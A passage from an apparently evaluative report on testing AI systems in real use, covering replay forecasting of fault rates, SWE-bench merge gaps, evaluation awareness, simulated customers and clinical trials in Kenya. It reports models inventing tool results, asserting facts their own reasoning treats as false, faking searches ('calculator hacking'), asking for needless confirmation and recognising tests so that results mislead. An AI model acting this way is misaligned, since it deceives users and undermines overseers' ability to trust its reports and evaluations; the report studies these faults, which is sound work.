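Ȳ is the system's average result. The σ term measures how much its rank varies across the three tests, and IQR, the interquartile range, measures the spread of the middle half of its results across scenarios. A high average raises the score, and variation in rank or results lowers it. But Patel and colleagues have not yet fitted the weights α, β and γ, or settled the form of the equation. If one assistant averages 80% but changes rank often, and another averages a steady 75%, either could come first, depending on the weights. The score also gives no error rate, so it could not show whether an assistant meets the supplier's limit.

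There is little evidence for the proposal, as its proponents acknowledge. It comes from one industrial field and largely from extensions of a benchmark that several proponents helped to build. They have no data linking rankings to outcomes such as how often operators override an agent. The three tests are still worth using, because they need no new theory and can show when a ranking depends on one type of question.

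### Why a model's score is not a system's score

Even a benchmark that measured the right property and ranked models reliably would leave out much of the system an organisation buys. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as B = f(M, S, C), where the behaviour B of a system in use depends on the model M, the scaffold S and the context C. The scaffold is everything built around the model, such as instructions, memory, data retrieval, tools and the user interface. The context includes the users, the tasks and the arrangements for human oversight. In this report's terms, M and S belong to the configuration, while C is the setting in which the organisation uses it.

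Two clinics might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other has the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both clinics the same score, although their patients would get different advice.

The researchers support the argument with an audit of 16 benchmarks. Two outside coders checked whether each benchmark scored eight aspects of interaction, such as asking for missing information or keeping track of earlier messages. None scored verification support, which means helping users check an answer, for example by stating assumptions or sources. Only one, τ-bench, earned even partial credit for scoring users' control over how the system reaches its answer. The researchers accept that a different list of aspects would give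 different results. The audit still matters to the supplier, because its staff would need to check draft replies quickly and none of these benchmarks measures how easy that is.

The study also tested whether one scaffold has the same effect on different models. Three models answered medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders scored the answers from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table shows average scores for verification support on the 12 questions that left out relevant information.

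| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Llama's score was lower with them, but the differences between its four sets of instructions could be due to chance. Each combination of model and instructions was tested on 12 questions, and newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the figures are no guide to current products. The contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is still large enough to show that buyers cannot assume instructions that work with one model will work with another. If the supplier's vendor replaces the underlying model, the supplier should retest the whole configuration, even if the instructions stay the same.

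A model's score can understate a system's performance as well as overstate it. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that evidence about a model gives an upper bound for claims about its deployment, but their own test contradicts this, since Claude did much better with a suitable scaffold than with plain instructions.

Holding the scaffold fixed and changing only the model is one proposed answer to the common objection that tests of whole systems cannot be compared because every deployment is different. If the supplier builds its own assistant, it could do this by giving each candidate model the same instructions and account tools. If it is choosing between vendors' finished products, it can give each product the same queries, but it will not learn which component caused a difference.

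The paper's reporting template would help with either approach. It has fields for the level of the claim, the evidence at each level, the scaffold, the context and the range of configurations that the evidence covers, and "not measured" is a valid entry. A vendor that leaves the scaffold blank has reported a score for a model, even if it markets the score as something else.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) gives practical advice on testing the system itself. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) treats leaderboards as a possible starting point that rarely provides full coverage. For example, a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy. The guidance recommends that evaluators:

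- access the system in the same way as its users, with the same tools, filters and memory
- isolate the test from live systems, so that a mistake cannot change a real account
- choose tasks that reflect the system's purpose and cover the relevant topics and ways of failing
- include the different ways in which people phrase requests, including indirect and malicious ones.

The supplier could follow this advice by connecting the assistant to copies of customer accounts with the live tariff rules. A test that pastes the correct balance into each question would miss any fault in how the assistant retrieves it. Singapore AISI gives no measurements showing that its approach predicts performance better, and it acknowledges that results from different deployments remain hard to compare. The advice is still sound, because each recommendation removes a known difference between the test and the system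 in use.

### Passing the test and being acceptable at work

Many benchmarks replace human judgement with an automatic check, which saves money but can change what counts as success. Software is a good example because the people who would normally judge the work are available to consult. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects written in Python. An AI system proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In ordinary practice, a project's maintainers would also review the change before merging it into the project.

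METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared whether AI-written code passes the benchmark with whether a project's maintainers would accept it. "PRs" are pull requests, or proposed code changes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

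METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores after an adjustment for variation in their judgements, and 34.9 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a team might tolerate. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem.

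The test was harder for the AI systems than ordinary work, because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR suggests that better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the systems cannot meet the maintainers' standard. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed. Only four reviewers took part, though the gap appeared in all three projects.

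Automatic checks can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular change and did not allow for other solutions. METR found little sign of this in a small check, where the tests rejected a valid solution on 1 of 27 problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can partly cancel out, a plausible total score does not show that the individual judgements are right.

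The supplier should not assume that the 24-point gap applies to its own case, because it was measured on software and those particular models. But the supplier can use the same method. Its advisers could review a sample of replies that the vendor's grader has passed, mixed with replies written by staff, with the writers' names removed. This would show how often the supplier would send a reply that the grader passed, and how often advisers would reject a colleague's work.

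### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful, mainly because an organisation can run or consult them cheaply before it signs a contract or commits staff and customers to a system. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of processing time on high-end chips for their whole study. An organisation comparing three products on a few hundred questions would need far less.

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out weak candidates. In Zhu's data, an overall index predicted scores on unseen economic benchmarks fairly well, so a product whose model ranks far below others of the same age is probably a poor candidate for demanding office work. A test based on the task itself is more direct. If an assistant often misreads a simple tariff table, the supplier has little reason to try it on hardship queries. But an assistant that reads the table correctly may still give bad advice about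 entitlements.

Before rejecting a product on a low score, the supplier should read some of the failed answers. Desai and colleagues found that formatting problems alone could change model rankings on some benchmarks. For example, an assistant may lose points for writing "£42.10 in credit" where the scoring program expects "−42.10". A poor scaffold can also lower a good model's score. If a configuration fails for a reason the vendor can easily fix, the supplier can ask for a new version and repeat the test.

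Fixed tests are also good for regression checks, in which an organisation repeats the same questions after a change to see whether anything has become worse. Singapore AISI recommends keeping pre-release tests for this purpose. The questions do not have to match the supplier's mix of customers, because the organisation is comparing two versions of the same assistant.

The supplier can start such a set with the 12 past queries on which the assistant made serious errors during the replay. It could add routine queries that the assistant handled correctly and run the whole set whenever the vendor changes the configuration. If an update brings back an old error, the supplier should delay the update until the vendor has explained the error. Even if the update passes, the supplier still needs to test it on fresh queries, since the vendor may have corrected those 12 answers without fixing the cause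 of the errors.

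## Replaying past use with a new system

A regression set shows whether an update has brought back old mistakes. It doesn't give an error rate for ordinary use, because the supplier chose its questions deliberately. Replay can give a rough error rate, as in the supplier's test on 600 of its own past queries. (The supplier's figures are invented.) OpenAI has used replay on a far larger scale and compared its forecasts with what happened after release, which directly tests how well replay predicts.

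### The method, step by step

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast the behaviour of a new model, X, from conversations that people have already had with an older model, Y. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. What remains is called the prefix.
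3. Have X write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to live use.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
5. Freeze the measures, by fixing the instructions that an automated grader (a language model that scores replies) will follow for each fault.
6. Calculate the share of replies with each fault c. This share, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the share after release.
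7. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

Step 6 needs no conversion because a random sample contains common and unusual requests in roughly their natural proportions. A set of difficult prompts doesn't, so if a model fails on 10% of the set, the developer still has to find out how often users send such prompts before it can estimate how often ordinary replies fail.

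The method regenerates one reply per conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their estimates from simulating several turns.

### How well the forecasts did

The test covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the others concern dishonesty or evasion, such as making up a tool's results. All were rare. In real use of GPT-5.4, the graders found between 2 and 322 cases of each fault per 100,000 replies. The supplier's replay, by comparison, found serious errors in 2% of replies, or 2,000 per 100,000.

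For the three earlier models, the researchers used outcomes that already existed. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its main forecasts without seeing the results, though not entirely before the release.

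They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and that OpenAI already uses in its release decisions. The other assumed each fault would be as common as with the previous model.

Simulation was better than challenging prompts at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Among faults whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts. These comparisons cover only the harmful-content faults for which OpenAI had challenging prompts. Across all tracked faults with changes that large, simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

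The 1.5-fold filter makes both methods easier to judge, but it also makes simulation look better than it would in practice, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Without the filter, simulation was right in 20 of 27 comparisons and challenging prompts were right in 16. Three of the six large misses by challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where the prompts drew no faulty replies from any model.

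OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual fault rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of fault and release. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might have been predicted as 15 or about 7. The correlation overstates the simulation's accuracy, because a forecaster can score well just by knowing which faults are common and which are rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing changes.

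### Where the forecasts failed

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the "no change" forecast, which means that they put the hypothesis and the scoring rule on record in advance. The rule was the negative log-likelihood per reply:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number of those replies that have the fault. Lower scores are better, and the rule heavily penalises a forecast near zero for a fault that then appears. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed.

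The rates below, per 100,000 replies, show why the average hides large differences.

| Fault | "No change" forecast | Simulation forecast | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
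| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of 1.7 was about 21 times too low. A team relying on it would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, when it became three times as common. But simulation predicted the sharp rise in false claims about tools, which the "no change" forecast missed completely.

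Simulation predicted rates better than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A large predicted rise is therefore a good reason to read the replies behind it. A predicted fall is weaker evidence, as calculator hacking shows, and is not a good reason to stop looking for the fault.

Simulation's advantage over challenging prompts is also uncertain. Simulation gave better rate estimates for 6 of 9 faults, and the average difference was only just statistically significant. But the researchers corrected errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory. The forecasts they filed before GPT-5.4's release did not beat either simpler method by a significant margin.

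The search for unlisted faults has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, run afterwards on a simulation of that release, would have caught it. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common fault. They used OpenAI's private conversation data, so outsiders cannot repeat the main test.

### Separating two sources of error

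A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from live use, or because people send the new model different requests from those in the sample. Williams and colleagues separated the two after GPT-5.4's release by replaying conversations from GPT-5.4 itself. If the errors are written as ratios, the total is the product of the two parts:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

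The first bracket compares GPT-5.4's real rate with a replay of its own conversations. Both use requests from the same release, so a difference points to the environment. The second bracket changes only the source of the conversations. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the two effects cancel out and the forecast looks perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed it, but the GPT-5.4 forecasts predate the fix.

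The age of the conversations had a smaller effect. For a typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the live system. Williams and colleagues conclude that recent conversations are probably better than a sample from a long period. An energy supplier has a further reason to prefer recent conversations, because queries after a cold January or a price rise will differ from those in July.

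The supplier can run a small version of the environment check. If it kept the assistant's 300 uncorrected pilot drafts, it can replay the same queries through the same configuration and have advisers score both sets of drafts. A clear difference in serious errors would suggest a fault in the replay set-up, such as missing account data. A small difference could be chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

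### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. It might be more careful because it expects to be graded, or more careless because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts from evaluations and real conversations, and answered questions about where they came from. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

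These scores come from asking the models directly, so they show what a model can recognise when prompted, not whether it would consider the matter unprompted or act on it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also measured behaviour, in 37 smaller open models. They found that only one of 15 correlations between their measures was significant. How well a model spots tests was strongly correlated with how much the framing of a request changes its behaviour. Because the other measures were only weakly related, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in use.

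Their results also contradict the idea that models behave well only when watched. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Wording can therefore affect safety behaviour, but current commercial models are much more capable than the ones tested and may react differently.

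*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

Replay makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, because real users wrote the inputs. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as evaluations, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within 2.6 times the rate in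 real conversations.

That close match comes from favourable conditions, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation, and the older model's style remains in the text. Li and colleagues found that this style affects how test-like a transcript seems. Conversations with Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect, which accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in scores however many were regenerated.

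None of this work measured whether evaluation awareness changes the accuracy of answers about bills. The supplier can still check how artificial its tests look by mixing its test queries with real ones and asking a model to tell them apart. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) made a similar comparison, using records of the UK AI Security Institute's use of a coding assistant as the real cases. If a model can easily pick out the supplier's test queries, the supplier should replace them with queries in customers' own words.

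### Systems that use tools

A chatbot that only talks can be replayed from the text of the conversation, but an agent that looks up or changes records also needs results from its tools. Those results depend on files and accounts that have changed since, and the test must not use live systems.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 of their colleagues' coding sessions with GPT-5.4, which they used to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. They gave the simulating model four aids:

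- the original session, so that an identical request receives an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a searchable store of past tool requests and results
- read-only access to network services.

To test how realistic the simulated sessions were, the researchers showed a model based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation looked real to one model, but that doesn't establish that it was accurate. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gives better evidence of accuracy, because it produced rates of misconduct similar to the real ones.

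*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a cheaper version for agents that investigate technical faults. It records every tool result in a past case and gives the same results to a new model or a model with new instructions. The paper does not report any test results for this method yet. It should work well as long as the new system makes the same requests as the old one, but there will be no recorded result for a different request. OpenAI's simulator has a milder form of this weakness, since the original session is less helpful when the new model takes different steps.

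For the billing assistant, the supplier's copies of customer accounts have to show each account as it stood on the day of the query. If a customer asked about a March bill but the assistant sees the October balance, a good reply will look wrong. The supplier should also replace any tool that changes an account, such as one that issues a refund, with a dummy that records the request and returns a plausible result.

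### Replay without private logs

Most outside evaluators have no access to a developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their test by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their conversations published. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would have the lower rate of a fault, against 50% for guessing.

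Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that results varied widely around the averages. They needed a range of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of the forecasts. Errors were about 37 times larger for six faults involving tools and longer tasks than for the other faults. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of those sampled contained only a greeting.

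Outsiders also rarely see a model's written reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to mislead. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error of misconduct forecasts only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Evaluators can use public conversations to compare models from different companies on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. They acknowledge that both rankings may simply reflect the models' general quality, and that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models.

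An organisation with no records of past use could use public conversations to compare how candidate models behave in ordinary chat. The energy supplier would learn very little about serious errors from these conversations, because they don't include its tariffs or its customers' accounts.

### What a few hundred records can support

The supplier cannot match OpenAI's numbers, but it is looking for much commoner faults and has people who can check each reply against an account. Most of the procedure still works on 600 records:

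- Draw the records at random from recent months. If hardship queries are scarce, draw extra ones and restore their true share when calculating an overall rate.
- Remove the adviser's reply and everything after it. Check the earlier messages too, because an adviser may already have stated the balance, and the assistant could just repeat it.
- Write down what counts as a serious error before generating any replies.
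- Have advisers read every reply, including for faults that nobody expected. At this scale the supplier does not need an automated grader.
- Mix in the replies that staff originally sent, without names, and score them by the same rule.
- Record the predicted rates, and compare them with the rates in live use if the assistant goes ahead.

Scoring the original staff replies gives the supplier its own "no change" forecast. If advisers made serious errors in 9% of the same hardship queries, the assistant's 8.3% would still exceed the 1% limit, but the supplier would learn that its present service exceeds it too.

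A replay of 600 replies gives the supplier enough evidence to stop a bad release, and the supplier can read every serious error to see what went wrong. It is much less useful for showing that a release is safe, because a fault that affects one reply in 10,000 has only about a 6% chance of appearing in the replay.

### Privacy

Customers did not write to the supplier to test software, and their messages may mention illness, debt or a partner who has left. OpenAI's researchers used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve models, had software remove identifying details first, and published only totals. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

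Each protection makes the sample less representative. People who refuse permission may ask about different things from those who agree. If the supplier leaves out attachments, the sample will miss customers who send a photograph of a meter or a letter from a debt adviser. Removing details can also change the right answer, since a customer's illness may entitle them to help. The supplier could replace names and account numbers with consistent substitutes, keep the facts that affect the bill, and run the replay on its own systems instead of sending the records to the vendor. Before it starts, its data protection staff need to confirm that it may use the records this way. They should also list the kinds of customers the sample excludes, so that nobody applies the result to them.

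### What replay leaves out

Replay stops at the new system's reply, so it cannot show how the customer would have reacted. The old record may contain her next message, but that message responded to the original reply. A customer who receives a confusing reply might ask again, give up or phone, and the supplier would not see any of this in a replay.

Simulated customers can fill part of the gap. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in Brazil. A language model plays a customer who responds to each reply, and simulated tools stand in for the bank's systems. The researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of a card-delivery agent. Failure scores from the simulated and real conversations had a correlation of 0.74, though four versions are too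 few to make that figure reliable. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two.

The simulated customers also wrote far too much. In real conversations, 89.0% of customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. An agent that copes with full explanations may struggle with a short message such as "card not here". Nubank therefore uses simulation to choose which versions to trial live, not to replace live trials. The simulation also doesn't test the bank's real systems, including their delays and faults. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, but the comparison with real conversations is detailed enough to show the simulator's weaknesses.

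Past records also leave out people who have never used the service. If the assistant answers at night, it may attract customers who could not phone during the day, and quick answers may prompt questions that people would not have waited in a queue to ask. Williams and colleagues give the same warning about models with major new abilities, which people will use for things that do not appear in older conversations.

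Replaying past use also misses rare attacks. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a few hundred records will miss much more common ones. Someone trying to trick the assistant into revealing another customer's address will also try methods that nobody used on human advisers. The supplier therefore needs red-teaming even if its replay results are good.

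An entirely new use has no past records to replay. A supplier that launches a tariff for electric cars has to write or simulate test cases, which brings back the problem of artificial tests. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, reduce this problem by generating several versions of each simulated step, asking a copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and keeping the most convincing one. This makes it harder for the model to recognise a test, but it doesn't show what owners of electric cars will ask. The supplier can learn that from the first few hundred real queries, so it should have staff answer them and keep the records for a later replay.

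## From system output to results for people and work

Replay tests the billing assistant only up to its reply. A customer who asks the energy supplier for help with her bills still has to read the reply, believe it and apply for support. If she doesn't apply, her debt keeps growing even if the reply was accurate.

### The steps between a reply and a result

A correct reply helps a customer only if several other things go right.

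| Step | What has to happen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The customer mentions the facts that matter | She doesn't say that she has lost her job, so the reply covers only payment dates |
| Reading | She reads the part that applies to her | The support scheme appears in the fifth paragraph |
| Reliance | She trusts the reply as much as it deserves | After an earlier wrong bill, she ignores it |
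| Action | She applies for support | The form asks for papers that she can't find |
| Outcome | She receives the support | Her application waits in a queue for months |

Losses at these steps compound. Suppose 100 eligible customers ask the assistant about support. At the replay's error rate of 8.3% for hardship queries, about 92 get a reply without a serious error. If 90% of those customers read it, 80% of the readers believe it, 70% of those who believe it apply and 90% of the applicants receive support, about 42 of the original 100 get help. (These percentages, like the supplier's other figures, are invented.) A better model that gave 98 customers a reply without a serious error, instead of 92, would help about 3 more people. A shorter application form that raised the share who apply from 70% to 85% would help about 9 more, which the supplier could not learn from testing the assistant's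 replies.

The calculation leaves out customers who would have found the scheme without the assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose measuring what a system adds, which they call utility:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a person's ability to reach a goal, and measuring it may require several measures. C(before) can mean the person's ability before they first used the system, or their ability without it at the same point in time. For example, the supplier's advisers might work from the assistant's drafts. Comparing their accuracy with and without drafts today shows whether the drafts help. Comparing their unaided accuracy today with their unaided accuracy six months ago shows whether they are learning from the drafts or losing skill. The choice matters because the drafts could improve an adviser's work today while weakening her ability to do it alone.

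Mondal and Bhardwaj support their argument with 28 cases in which systems scored well but did not prove useful in practice. One is a hospital model for predicting sepsis that had looked strong in internal tests. In use, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients. All the cases are failures, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Some of the systems, including the sepsis model, are not generative AI.

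### People using models that do well alone

A language model can do well on a task that people still get wrong with its help. In an Oxford-led randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some using one of three language models. A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that people with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care. They were worse at identifying the relevant conditions, although the models had performed strongly alone. People gave the models incomplete information and struggled to use the models' suggestions.

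Expertise does not necessarily solve the problem. The same paper describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with the usual reference sources. The model again did well on its own. Fifty physicians are too few to rule out a small benefit. The members of the public in the larger study were not ill, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it well.

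A test in which the tester supplies all the facts would have missed the first of these problems. If the supplier's test queries all state the customer's income, benefits and payment history, the organisation will learn little about how the system responds to customers who write "can't pay this, what now".

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied how clinicians use advice from a language model in real visits. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during the visit. A green tick means it has found no problem, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open, and a red alert interrupts the work until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician still makes every decision. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

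*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave AI Consult, a decision-support tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Outside physicians rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In visits from the main seven-week period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The reduction in treatment errors equals one fewer visit with such an error for about every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

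The tool had much less effect in its first month. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. For the control group, the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, but clinicians often did not act on them. Some advice arrived late because the software was slow, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. In one case, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant who later died, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

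Penda made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month (95% interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and 12.7% afterwards (6.8% to 18.3%). Because these intervals overlap and Penda also changed the software, the study cannot show how much the coaching contributed. It does show that results from the launch month can be a poor guide to later ones.

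### What happened to the patients

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Experts decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

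| Measure | Study | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors, with GPT-4.1 rating the notes | Korom and colleagues | 21.5% fewer |
| Treatment errors, with physicians rating the notes | Korom and colleagues | 12.7% fewer |
| Appropriate treatment plan, with experts rating the notes | Agweyu and colleagues | Odds 1.71 times as high |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | Korom and colleagues | 3.8%, against 4.3% without it; not significant |
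| Treatment failure within 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues | 2.2%, against 2.0% without it; not significant |

In the last row, the raw counts show slightly more treatment failures with the tool, but the clinics had contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. But only about 20 in 1,000 patients had a treatment failure, so a reduction close to 13 per 1,000 would be proportionally large.

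The table does not establish that the effect is weaker when measured in patients rather than in notes. The share of patients who were not feeling better fell from 4.3% to 3.8%, a relative fall of about 12%, which is close to the fall in treatment errors. This difference may be real or may be due to chance, because bad outcomes were rare and the studies were too small to detect a modest change in them. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

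Clinicians in the trial also often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that had led to red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases. Unlike in the first study, clinicians had no added incentives to use the tool, so the result is closer to what an organisation would get if it installed the software and did nothing more to encourage its use. If some control-group clinicians had used the tool in the earlier study, what they learned from it would also have narrowed the difference between the groups.

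Public accounts of the trial can leave a different impression. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, has an accurate headline that leaves out the trial's main outcome. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinician referred a child to a specialist after the tool checked her work, and that she would otherwise have sent him home. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account shows that every step can work, but in the trial this did not happen often enough to produce a clear difference in treatment failure.

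### Better notes and better decisions

The evidence of improvement in Kenya comes mainly from reviewers who read the clinicians' notes and never met the patients. These reviewers could not see a symptom that the clinician missed or did not write down. AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care.

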